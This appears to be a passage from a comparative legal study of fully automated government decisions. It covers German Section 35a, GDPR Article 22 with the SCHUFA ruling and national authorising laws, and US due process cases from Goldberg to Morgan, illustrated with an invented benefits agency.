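The state's bar association pointed out that the law requires an authority to consider what people tell it but does not expressly oblige it to ask them. The association proposed a duty to give people a suitable opportunity to provide this information. The government refused for three reasons, according to the papers of the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg. It argued that the duty to consider information already implied a chance to give it, and that procedures vary too much for one general rule about how to ask. It also wanted to keep the state's wording identical to the federal Act.

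The bar association had the better argument. The Administrative Procedure Act lets authorities skip the hearing when they issue a decision with the help of automatic devices, and Ludwigs and Velling think this exception also covers full automation. They accept the exception partly because Section 24(1) makes up for the missing hearing, but the section can do that only if people know that a decision is coming and where to send their information. If an agency asked the woman to confirm her starting date before issuing the notice, it would learn about the mistake in time.

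### A fee notice that passes and a permit that fails

German households pay a monthly fee for public broadcasting, and the regional broadcasters issue notices to people who fall behind. VGH München's *Urteil v. 06.02.2025* (2025), a judgment of Bavaria's highest administrative court, describes a 2021 notice to one man for €33.73. He owed five monthly fees of €17.50, or €87.50, and had paid €61.77. The total was the remaining €25.73 plus a late-payment surcharge of €8.

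A notice of this kind meets both conditions. The legal permission comes from Section 10a of the states' treaty on the broadcasting fee, published by Gesetze Bayern and in force since June 2020. The notice also requires no choice or evaluation, because the rate is fixed and the payments are recorded in an account. As long as the rules also fix the surcharge, a clerk and a program should both arrive at €33.73. Section 10a itself excludes decisions that involve discretion, so this limit applies even to broadcasters that the general Act doesn't cover.

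Suppose a homeowner wants to build a garage one metre from the boundary, where the building rules require three. The law says the authority "may" grant an exemption, and a separate provision permits fully automated garage permits. The application meets Section 35a's condition that a law permit automation, but not its condition that the decision involve no discretion. To decide whether to grant the exemption, the authority has to weigh the owner's reasons against the neighbour's interests, and Section 35a requires an official to do that.

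The same authority could still automate its ordinary garage permits if the law obliged it to approve every plan that kept the required distance. Its program would issue those permits and pass requests for exemptions to staff. The program could decide on exemptions itself only if the legislature had expressly permitted this, because that more specific provision would take precedence over Section 35a.

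### One lawful outcome, internal guidelines and vague terms

Sometimes a statute grants discretion but the circumstances leave only one lawful way to use it. German lawyers call this a reduction of discretion to zero. Ludwigs and Velling argue that such a decision is in substance a bound decision, so Section 35a should allow a machine to issue it. Most of the scholars they cite, including Braun Binder, agree, but Windoffer would still exclude full automation because the statute grants discretion.

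When only one outcome is left, whether a program can make the decision depends largely on why. The reason may be general. If the building authority's guideline grants an exemption whenever the neighbour has agreed in writing and two metres remain free, a program can test for both facts. The reason may also lie in the particular case, for example when the owner's disability and the shape of the plot together make a refusal indefensible. Somebody then has to study the case to know that no discretion remains. Ludwigs and Velling accept automation only when the reason is general, on the technical ground that an algorithm could not yet make such an individual assessment. That was a judgement about the software of 2023 and is no longer safe to rely on. Braun Binder also doubts, on legal grounds, that automation is allowed when the reason lies in the particular case. The legal argument is more durable,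 because working out whether any choice remains is itself part of exercising discretion.

Internal guidelines bind an authority to treat like cases alike, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer class them as a borderline case of permissible automation. An authority could write a rigid guideline and use it to justify having no official look at cases in which parliament gave it discretion. The permission condition offers some protection, because a guideline cannot replace the legal provision that allows automation.

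Some statutes grant discretion but indicate what the outcome should normally be. Martini and Nink would also bar machines from deciding under these statutes, because the authority must check each case for unusual features that require a different result. Ludwigs and Velling endorse this limit. The same reasoning ought to apply to many guidelines. A guideline that covers typical garages does not settle what to do about an unusual one, so a program that applies it should at least be able to recognise such a case and pass it to an official.

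Section 35a would also let a machine make a bound decision that depends on a vague legal term such as "prevailing public interest", which leaves no margin of assessment because courts review it in full. Yet applying that term may be much harder than making a simple discretionary choice about paying in instalments.

### Whether discretion is the right line

That mismatch is the main objection to Section 35a, and Martini and Nink illustrate it with the same term. Several other scholars would read the section broadly, so that it also bars machines from making such decisions. They argue that the legislature excluded decisions with a margin of assessment because vague terms are complex, and that full court review doesn't make a term simpler to apply.

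Buoso, as summarised by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, reaches a similar position from the wording of Section 35a. The legislature could have written "bound decision" but instead required that there be no discretion and no margin of assessment, and Buoso takes this to be a difference in meaning. On this view, the rule should cover only simple decisions that computers can handle easily and courts can review fully, and the presence of discretion should not be the main test. Buoso would also rule out automation where the authority must balance interests, as in planning, or where third parties or other authorities must take part.

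Ludwigs and Velling reply that the text mentions only discretion and the margin of assessment, and that nothing in the legislative history supports a wider exclusion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer regret the result but agree about the history. Ludwigs and Velling also consider the problem less serious in practice, because the duty under Section 24(1) to consider individual facts will usually take complex cases out of the automated process. This second reply is weaker, because Section 24(1) helps when a program lacks facts, but a program with all the facts can still be wrong about whether a public interest prevails.

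Another critic, Stegmüller, thinks the rule is already too strict and calls the discretion condition a "massive brake" on electronic government. Critics on both sides might prefer the test in the Tax Code, which requires an official when a case needs one, however the law classifies the decision. That test also adapts as technology improves. But the authority itself judges which cases need an official, and tax authorities keep their criteria for this secret.

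Ludwigs and Velling's reading of the present law is hard to fault. On policy, the critics are right that discretion is a rough proxy for difficulty, but outsiders can check it. A homeowner's lawyer can point to the word "may" in a statute, but she knows far less than the authority about what its software can handle. A test based on difficulty would also permit more automation with every improvement in software. The discretion test would not, because the committee's reason for it, that a person should make the choice, applies however good the software is.

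### What follows from a breach

Under German law, an unlawful decision takes effect and stands unless the person challenges it in time or the authority withdraws it, whereas a void decision never has any effect. If an authority automates a decision without the required permission, the decision is normally unlawful but not void. One reason is that the line between partial and full automation is too unclear to justify treating the decision as void.

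Section 35a regulates how an authority decides, so automating a decision without permission is a procedural error. Under Section 46 of the Act, a court will not set a decision aside for such an error if it clearly made no difference to the outcome. A challenge to a bound decision based on automation alone is therefore unlikely to succeed. Suppose the fictitious agency came under Section 35a and had no permission to automate. The 9,600 people a week who really owe the stated sum would have received the same demand from an official, so their challenges would probably fail under Section 46. The other 400 could have their notices set aside anyway, because the stated debts are wrong.

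Courts have also allowed authorities to correct the error later. In 2016 a Bavarian broadcaster sent two fee notices to a man who refused to pay on grounds of conscience. He objected, a member of staff reviewed the notices, and in June 2017 the broadcaster rejected his objection in a signed decision. He later argued that the notices were void because no law at the time permitted full automation. VGH München refused him leave to appeal in *Keine Befreiung von der Rundfunkbeitragspflicht aus Gewissensgründen* (2021). The court treated the original procedure and the objection as a single procedure that ended with an employee's decision, so the notices no longer counted as fully automated. It added that the objection decision would have cured the defect even if the notices had been void. Munich's lower administrative court reasoned the same way in VG München's *Gerichtsbescheid v. 18.10.2021*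 (2021), and Ludwigs and Velling report a similar ruling from North Rhine-Westphalia.

Scholars disagree about this cure. Section 45 of the Act lists procedural errors that an authority can correct afterwards, and a breach of Section 35a is not among them. Ludwigs and Velling would apply Section 45 by analogy. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer reject a cure, arguing that a human decision requires new proceedings and produces a new decision rather than correcting the old one. The courts' approach is practical, but it turns a rule meant to prevent the automation of certain decisions into a right to human review on request. A person who uses that right can no longer challenge the decision on the ground that it was automated. The Bavarian man could have gone straight to court without objecting, and the broadcaster would then have had no objection decision to rely on, though a court might still have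 found that the error did not affect what he owed.

An authority that automates a discretionary decision without legal permission breaks Section 35a and also fails to exercise its discretion, which is an error in the substance of the decision. Ludwigs and Velling consider that failure incurable. A homeowner whose exemption was refused by a program could have the refusal set aside without proving that an official would have granted the exemption. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that Martini and Nink think such a decision may even be void. Ludwigs and Velling cite Hornung, who would treat a decision as void only for especially gross breaches, such as automating a plainly unsuitable procedure that then produces obviously discriminatory decisions.

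Compensation is harder to obtain, because unlawful automation does not by itself make the state liable. The person has to show that officials culpably breached a duty owed to the person and that the breach caused a loss, for instance when the authority wrongly failed to take a case out of the automated process and the delay cost the person money.

### Why so few decisions come under the rule

Outside tax, German authorities have hardly used full automation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name the broadcasting fee and vehicle registration as the main practical examples under Section 35a, and mention a few other laws that permit it, such as those on electronic waste, batteries and federal travel expenses. They attribute the slow progress partly to the restrictive law but mostly to the difficulty of implementing digital systems. Germany's sixteen states and the federal government can each choose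 their own digital strategy, and many public servants have been reluctant to change.

Some automated decisions are much older than Section 35a. Traffic lights give drivers legally binding orders, and machines have long marked multiple-choice examinations. Read literally, the section would require a permission for these too. Some scholars read it more narrowly because they think such devices pose none of the dangers it guards against. Others find a permission for traffic lights in the road traffic regulations and, for examinations, would examine closely whether the machine's mark is the final decision or only helps prepare it.

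Decision support is far more common. The federal government has listed 79 fields of application for AI, including chatbots and number-plate recognition. Since 2017 the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used recordings of refugees' speech to help determine where they come from. Section 35a does not cover such systems as long as an official makes the decision, because the authority is then not acting "entirely" by automatic devices. Authorities may therefore use them without permission, including in discretionary cases.

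This gives the building authority an easy way to avoid the rule. It cannot let a program refuse the garage exemption, but it can let the program recommend a refusal and have an official accept it. If the official adopts the recommendation without weighing anything, nobody has exercised the discretion, and the homeowner can challenge the refusal on that ground. But she would have to prove what the official did, and Section 35a sets no minimum for what the official must do. The EU's Court of Justice has taken a stricter approach to automated scores under the GDPR, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

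## Whether a decision rests solely on automated processing: GDPR Article 22

The GDPR applies directly in every EU member state, to companies and public authorities alike. Article 22 can therefore require a person's involvement where the national code of administrative procedure does not. Whether it applies depends on how the decision was made and how strongly it affects the person, not on whether the decision is bound or discretionary. In the regulation's terms, the woman who receives an overpayment notice is the data subject, and the agency, which determines why and how to process her data, is the controller.

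### When the article applies

Under Article 22(1), people have a right not to face a decision that rests "solely on automated processing, including profiling", if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict whether they will repay a loan. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. The court held that the article applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has such an effect.

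The regulation does not define "decision", and the court reads the word broadly enough to include acts with no formal legal effect. A data match that only opens a file is probably not a decision, because nothing has happened to the woman yet. If the software also stops her current benefit while staff look into the file, that is a decision even if the agency calls it something else.

A decision does not rest solely on automated processing if a person has a real part in it. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the European data protection authorities said that this person should have the authority and competence to change the result, and warned controllers against token involvement. An agency would have a weak defence if its only evidence of involvement was an official approving a notice every fourteen seconds. Dutch courts have examined whether human involvement was sufficient in disputes between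 Uber and its drivers, and the EU's AI Act has separate rules on human oversight.

Administrative decisions nearly always have legal effects, even when they favour the person. If software alone approves a benefit application, the approval changes the applicant's legal position as much as a refusal would, so it must also fall under one of the article's exceptions. The alternative condition, a similarly significant effect, matters more for private business. Recital 71, the part of the regulation's preamble that explains Article 22, gives as examples the automatic refusal of online credit and online recruitment without human involvement.

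An agency would be wise to assume that Article 22 covers even its simplest notices. The article applies to automated processing "including profiling", which makes profiling just one example, and it does not require a decision to evaluate anything about a person. A government might still argue that simple arithmetic falls outside the article, because Recital 71 concerns decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" and subtracting one sum from another evaluates nothing about the woman. But a recital can only help to interpret an article and cannot narrow its text. The court did not have to decide whether simple arithmetic is covered, because a credit score is plainly profiling.

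### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

SCHUFA supplies banks and other businesses with scores that estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. After SCHUFA gave a bank negative information about a woman whom the court calls OQ, the bank refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

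Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which saw a gap in the law. If the bank alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give her an explanation under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to give her one but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if producing the score counted only as preparation, organisations could circumvent Article 22 by having one produce the score and another make the decision.

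Public authorities split work in the same way. Suppose the fictitious agency buys a fraud score from a contractor, and its officials stop payments to nearly everyone who scores above 80. The contractor's score would probably count as a decision even though an official signs every stop. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner drew a wider conclusion, comparing credit scores to the many AI systems that organisations use to prepare decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

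Critics object, with some justification, that the judgment leaves it unclear when a score counts as a decision. The court did not specify how heavily a bank must rely on the score. It referred to a score that plays a "determining role" and to refusals in almost all cases, but a bank that turns down 70% of low scorers does not clearly fit either description. The test also depends on how the recipient uses the score, so the same calculation may be a decision when it goes to one bank but only information when it goes to another, and the company that produces it cannot always tell which.

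It is also unclear whether the reasoning applies within a single authority. The judges stressed that three parties were involved, whereas when an agency runs its own software, the explanation and the decision are not split between different parties. But the risk of circumvention is the same, since an agency could escape the ban by adding an official to act on the program's output. On the other hand, agencies buy decision support because they expect it to influence officials. If every influential recommendation counted as a decision in its own right, the word "solely" would barely limit the ban.

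Acceptance rates do not resolve this either. In the fictitious agency, 96% of the draft notices are correct, so perfectly careful officials would accept 96% of them. A high acceptance rate may mean that officials rely on the program, or only that the program is usually right. In the homeowner's case, an official refused the garage exemption on a program's recommendation. She could make a reasonable argument, based on SCHUFA, that the recommendation was itself the decision, but she could not count on winning.

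### A ban that applies without an objection

Before SCHUFA, lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 applied only when someone invoked it. The text suggested that it did, because it grants a "right" and comes directly after the right to object to processing, in the chapter on data subjects' rights. On that reading, an agency could automate all its notices and involve an official only when somebody invoked the right.

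Others, including the data protection authorities in their guidelines, read the article as a ban. Recital 71 lists the cases in which such decisions "should be allowed", which implies that they are otherwise forbidden. The exception for explicit consent would also make little sense if these decisions were already allowed whenever the person did not object.

The CJEU held that Article 22(1) is a "prohibition in principle", which applies without the affected person having to invoke it. If Article 22 were only a right to object, an agency that sends 10,000 automated debt notices a week would have to deal only with the people who objected. Under a prohibition, all 10,000 notices breach the regulation when issued unless an exception applies, even if 9,600 of them state the debt correctly.

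The GDPR has no rule that voids a decision made in breach of Article 22, so whether the debt notice stands depends mainly on national administrative law. The woman can complain to the data protection authority, which can order the agency to stop the processing. If the authority rejects her complaint, a court must review that rejection in full. She can also claim compensation if the breach caused her damage. Fines are a weaker threat to governments than to companies, because member states may exempt their public authorities from them, as Germany does.

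### The exceptions and why governments rely on statute

Article 22(2) lifts the ban if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or member state law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

Public authorities can seldom use the contract exception, because they rarely handle benefits, fines or permits by contract. Consent is also an unreliable basis, because it must be freely given, and according to another recital this is unlikely where a public authority has clear power over the person. Someone who needs unemployment benefit to pay the rent can hardly refuse if the agency requires consent to automation on the application form. An agency could perhaps rely on consent if it offered an automated fast track alongside an ordinary procedure of equal quality, but it would still need staff for the ordinary procedure.

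The remaining exception is for decisions authorised by law, and a single statute can exempt a whole class of decisions from the ban without the consent of the people affected. Recital 71 specifically mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion. The national provisions that Section 35a requires before German authorities may automate decisions can also serve as authorising laws if they include adequate safeguards. A government that wants to automate decisions can therefore ask its parliament to pass such a law. In effect, Article 22 does little to guarantee that a human makes a public authority's decisions, because it allows automation once legislators have authorised it and attached conditions.

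EU law limits what those legislators can permit. The authorising law must contain suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. Decisions may not use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion, unless the person has explicitly consented or a proportionate law allows it on grounds of substantial public interest. This restriction would seldom affect an agency that compares wages with unemployment benefit, but it would apply to every disability claim because those claims involve health data.

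The CJEU added that an authorising law cannot set aside the regulation's general principles, which include accuracy. An EU member state that authorised income averaging like Robodebt's by statute would have difficulty meeting the accuracy principle.

### Whether an authorising law must offer a human

For decisions based on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires at least that the person can obtain human intervention from the controller, express a point of view and contest the decision. The paragraph does not mention decisions authorised by law, for which Article 22(2)(b) requires only "suitable measures".

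One reading is that legislators may choose safeguards other than human intervention, such as random checks or a good explanation. The drafting history supports this reading. The EU's legislators adopted a directive on data in police and criminal justice work on the same day in 2016 as the GDPR, and they included a right to human intervention in the directive's provision on authorising laws. Its omission from the equivalent GDPR provision therefore looks deliberate. The opposing view relies on recital 71 of the GDPR, under which automated decisions should carry a right to human intervention "in any case".

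In SCHUFA the CJEU followed the recital, holding that the measures in an authorising law include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision, together with technical steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. The court gave this guidance to the Wiesbaden judges, who had to assess a German statute; it was not resolving a dispute about a public authority. A government could try to reopen the point, but a national court is unlikely to ignore such a clear statement.

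The court required human review on request. It did not decide whether the person must be able to ask before the decision takes effect, whether collection has to stop in the meantime, or what the reviewer must examine. But the wording means that the intervention must come from the controller, so a right to go to court is no substitute for an official at the agency who can reconsider the case.

### Dutch, French and Irish authorising laws

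Article 40 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR contains a general exception to the ban. It permits automated decisions that are necessary to fulfil a legal obligation or perform a task in the public interest, unless they are based on profiling. Under this article, the fictitious agency could therefore let software compare wages with benefit payments and issue the notices, but not cut off people's benefits because they resemble earlier fraudsters.

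The exclusion of profiling is sensible, but it does not cover systems that only support a human's decision. In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to select applications, which staff then examined before the outcome. Since SCHUFA, an official's involvement at that stage is not enough by itself to show that a decision falls outside Article 22.

Article 40 also sets looser requirements for public bodies than for companies. Private controllers satisfy the duty to take suitable measures if they offer human intervention, a chance to state a view and a way to contest the decision. The article lists no specific measures for administrative bodies. Their safeguards come mainly from general administrative law, under which a person normally has six weeks to object and the authority must then reconsider the whole decision. That probably meets the standard in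 SCHUFA as long as a person conducts the reconsideration, but automating this step too would remove the safeguard.

French law closes that gap. Article 47 of the data protection act of 1978, as amended in 2018, allows fully automated administrative decisions about individuals on several conditions:

- The system may not process sensitive data.
- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and without that statement it is void.
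- The authority must control the system and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled the case.
- The authority may not decide an administrative appeal solely by automated means.

France's Constitutional Council upheld this scheme in June 2018. It held that, because of the duty to explain, an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. It also held that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis of a decision if secrecy prevents the authority from disclosing how the algorithm works. The French rules allow automation in more cases than the Dutch ones because they do not exclude profiling as such, but they set stricter requirements for the software. The woman in the example would know from her notice that a machine had produced it, and a person would have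 to answer her appeal.

Under section 57 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, the ban does not apply where legislation authorises or requires the automated decision and the decision grants what the person asked for. In all other cases, the controller must also let the person make representations, request human intervention and appeal. This resembles the Australian proposal to automate only favourable decisions, but it is less strict because it still allows automated adverse decisions. Officials do not have to be available to review decisions that nobody wants to contest. An overpayment notice would always require the additional safeguards.

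### What the person can learn about the logic

People cannot easily contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, so Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled that the agency owed her an explanation. When she tried to have the ruling enforced, the city of Vienna replied that the agency had already told her enough. The administrative court in Vienna then asked the Court of Justice how much the agency had to tell her.

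The Court of Justice held that the controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome.

That kind of explanation would be ideal for the woman with the mistyped starting date. The agency would have to tell her that the program found a debt because her wage record begins on 1 May, and that a start on 1 July would have produced none, so she would see the mistake at once. Critics of Australia's aged care algorithm have demanded that its equations be published. Outside experts would need such equations to test a system, but by the same standard, publishing them would not be enough to satisfy a claimant.

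A controller that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the particular case. A national law may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. However, Article 23 of the GDPR allows legislation to restrict people's rights where this is necessary and proportionate for aims such as taxation, so the judgment does not by itself oblige German tax offices to reveal which returns their software flags.

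### Decisions outside the GDPR

Article 22 protects only natural persons. If the fictitious agency also paid wage subsidies and used the same computer program to reclaim them, a sole trader could rely on the article but a limited company could not. Section 35a also covers automated decisions against companies. The GDPR applies only to personal data, so Article 22 does not cover orders issued through traffic lights either.

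Police forces, prosecutors and other authorities that deal with criminal offences or carry out criminal penalties follow Directive 2016/680 when they process data for those purposes. A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, so the rules people can rely on are mostly national. Under Article 11, member states must prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

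The directive has no exception for contract or consent, which makes sense because a suspect is in no position to bargain. Its ban does not cover favourable decisions unless they significantly affect the person in some other way. A case can move from one set of rules to the other. While the agency reclaims the woman's benefit as an ordinary debt, the GDPR applies. If it suspects fraud and sends the file to the public prosecutor, the national rules based on the directive govern what the prosecutor's software may do with it.

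### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed, but only in the same three situations as now. It would also loosen the contract exception by letting a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

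For public authorities, the direct effect would be small. The exception for authorising laws would keep its content, including the need for safeguards, and solely automated decisions would be forbidden outside the three permitted cases. The change to the contract exception would matter to public bodies that deal with people as customers or tenants. For example, a city-owned housing company that lets software choose its tenants now has trouble showing that automation is necessary, because staff could read the applications. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary even if staff could do the work.

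The Commission presented the change as a clarification, and business groups welcomed it on those terms. Companies want to know that they may automate a decision within the rules without first proving that no person could make it. Critics think the new wording changes the substance of the rule. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, argued in a February analysis that the changes to the necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. In a March position paper, EDRi (2026) also objected that the text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

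That concern is reasonable, since courts tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly and might read conditions for a permission more generously. It is weaker for benefits and fines, where the outcome depends on what the authorising law provides.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, largely shared the critics' view of the structure of Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to that structure. The Council presidency's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that several governments had asked for this and that the compromise kept the prohibition with its limited exemptions.

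The same note describes a new recital, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make that decision. A recital carries less weight than an article, but courts use recitals to interpret articles, as the SCHUFA judgment shows. The new recital could therefore give companies much of what the Commission had offered them, without changing the article's structure.

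By June, the presidency was defending its text against criticism that it simplified too little. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) lists more than a dozen simplifications to data protection law, none of them about automated decisions. It says simplification should not lead to substantive changes to the GDPR's core principles, and acknowledges that the lack of an impact assessment had made the proposal harder to examine.

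The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Germany had wanted an impact assessment, among other things. The public argument was mostly about cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the main amendments without mentioning Article 22, which suggests that the cautious approach of April survived.

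The European Parliament has yet to agree on its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them for their effect on privacy. Rudl reported in October that Parliament expected to be ready in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful, because on 7 December *Digital Omnibus*, a report by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, described the talks as paused after a split within the European People's Party, the largest group. Nordic business organisations were using the pause to press for stronger simplification.

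Parliament must have a position before it can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. The United Kingdom, no longer bound by EU law, has already replaced its version of Article 22, but the original wording remains in force in the EU.

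## Whether a fair hearing requires a human: due process in the United States

American federal law has no counterpart to Section 35a or Article 22. According to Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman's *United States* (2026), no act of Congress defines automated administrative decisions or sets out a legal basis for public authorities to use AI, and the White House budget office's memoranda on the subject bind only the executive branch. Anyone who wants a human to decide her case must therefore rely on the statute that governs her benefit or on the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment imposes the same limit on the states.

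To decide whether these Due Process Clauses apply, a court first asks whether the person stands to lose liberty or property. Property here includes a driving licence, a public job that the employer can end only for good cause, and a benefit to which a statute entitles everyone who qualifies. If the clauses apply, the government must tell the person what it intends to do and why, hear her answer, and leave the decision to someone neutral. The circumstances determine how elaborate the hearing must be and whether it must come before the loss. The two leading cases on that question concern people whose benefits the government wanted to stop.

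### Goldberg: speaking to the official who decides

In the late 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments without warning. After residents sued, the city adopted a procedure involving three officials. A caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient and recommended ending the aid. If a supervisor agreed, the recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the case. She could send this official a written statement but could not appear in person. If the official also agreed, payments stopped immediately, and a full hearing was available only afterwards.

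In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court found this procedure unconstitutional. Three people had looked at each case, but the recipient could not speak to the one who made the final decision. The judges thought that many recipients could not write well enough to defend themselves on paper, and that recipients cannot adapt a letter, as they can a conversation, to the points the official considers important. They also thought the caseworker could not safely speak for the recipient, because the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against the recipient.

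The recipient therefore had a right to a hearing before payments stopped. She could give her account orally, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer at her own expense. The decision-maker had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the original decision, and had to give reasons based only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing.

In 1970 the judges explained why a recipient must be able to speak, but they assumed that a person would listen because they had no reason to consider an alternative. Some of their reasons no longer exclude a machine, because software can now take an oral account and ask follow-up questions. Their rule on impartiality is a greater obstacle. A program that reviewed its own notices would have taken part in the original determination, and a second program from the same agency might rely on the same data and make the same mistakes.

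### Mathews: weighing three factors

Justice Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, complained that the majority had weighed the recipient's interests against the government's without indicating "what tomorrow's balance will be". Six years later, the Supreme Court weighed such interests differently in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

Eldridge had received disability benefits until the authorities concluded that he was no longer disabled. In such cases, a state agency sent a questionnaire, collected doctors' reports, told the recipient its provisional view and accepted a written reply. An oral hearing came only after payments had stopped, and a decision then took more than a year. Eldridge argued that he was entitled to the hearing before his payments stopped.

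The court ruled against him by six votes to two. It said that what due process requires generally depends on three factors:

- the private interest that the official action will affect;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive people of that interest, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

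Disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on poverty, so the majority expected a wrongful interruption to do less harm. Doctors' reports also suit a written procedure better than disputes about whether a witness is telling the truth. The majority concluded that hearings before termination would be expensive and add little accuracy. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

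In a passage especially important for mass decisions, the court wrote that the rules of procedure are shaped by the risk of error "as applied to the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions." Courts therefore look at how a system performs overall. This approach suits automation because a program applies the same method to everyone.

The other concerns reversal rates, which the parties put as high as 58.6%, for appeals against reconsideration decisions, and as low as 3.3%, for all benefit denials except those already corrected on reconsideration. The court treated these rates as relevant but not controlling, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal.

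### The balance applied to 10,000 notices

Suppose the fictitious agency could have an official check every overpayment notice before it goes out, at a cost of $25 a notice, or $250,000 a week. Checking would cut the share of wrong notices from 4% to 1.5%, so 250 fewer people a week would receive one. If a wrong notice does $1,200 of harm on average, counting money wrongly collected, time and hardship, the checks would avoid $300,000 of harm a week. That is $50,000 more than they cost, so the balance favours having a human check the notices. These figures, like the others for this agency, are invented.

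The result depends on how many errors the officials find:

| Share of notices still wrong after checking | Wrong notices avoided | Harm avoided | Harm avoided minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 250 | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| 2% | 200 | $240,000 | −$10,000 |
| 3% | 100 | $120,000 | −$130,000 |

To justify their cost, the officials must catch at least 209 of the 400 errors, or just over half. They could hardly do that if they spent only fourteen seconds on each notice. If an official's hour costs the agency $50, $25 pays for half an hour, and the agency needs 125 officials working forty-hour weeks.

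Courts do not do this arithmetic, and the majority in *Mathews* said that cost alone is not decisive. An average of $1,200 also does not show how unevenly the harm falls. A wrong notice may lead one person to spend an afternoon on the telephone and another to lose her home, and the majority in *Goldberg* relied on that kind of desperate need. Officials may also introduce errors of their own by cancelling debts that people owe.

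The sum also compares human checking only with doing nothing, although *Mathews* expressly mentions substitute safeguards. Suppose the agency spends $2 a case asking people to confirm their employment dates before it sends a notice, and their answers prevent 200 wrong notices. That avoids $240,000 of harm for $20,000. The remaining 200 errors would do $240,000 of harm, so having officials check every notice for $250,000 would not be worthwhile even if they caught every error. On these numbers, the *Mathews* balance favours asking the woman to confirm her dates over having an official read her file.

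The court's calculation also gives no weight to having a person listen. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, objected in the year of the ruling that the court's concern with accuracy neglected dignity, transparency and social trust, according to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025). The objection matters for automation because, if only accuracy and cost count, a sufficiently good program will always be preferable to a human official.

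### Morgan: whoever decides must consider the evidence

An older line of cases concerns the decision-maker's own duties. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum rates that market agencies could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The governing Act required a "full hearing" first. An examiner took the testimony, and the market agencies claimed that the Secretary issued his order without considering it.

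In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that an order was not valid without a hearing, and that the Secretary's own description of what he had done did not settle whether he had held one. The ruling is famous for the principle that the one who decides must hear, where "hear" means consider. Subordinates may take evidence and summarise it, but the officer who makes the decision must personally weigh it, according to LexPlug's study guide to the case.

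Under this principle, a program may organise a file much as the examiner did, but an official who signs the program's draft without considering the evidence has not "heard" the case. However, the ruling concerned the meaning of "full hearing" in a particular statute and arose from a formal proceeding, so it does not require an official to weigh the evidence behind every computer-generated letter. It is also closer to the Australian technique of naming an office-holder than to a general right to a human decision-maker, because the statute had already given the decision to the Secretary.

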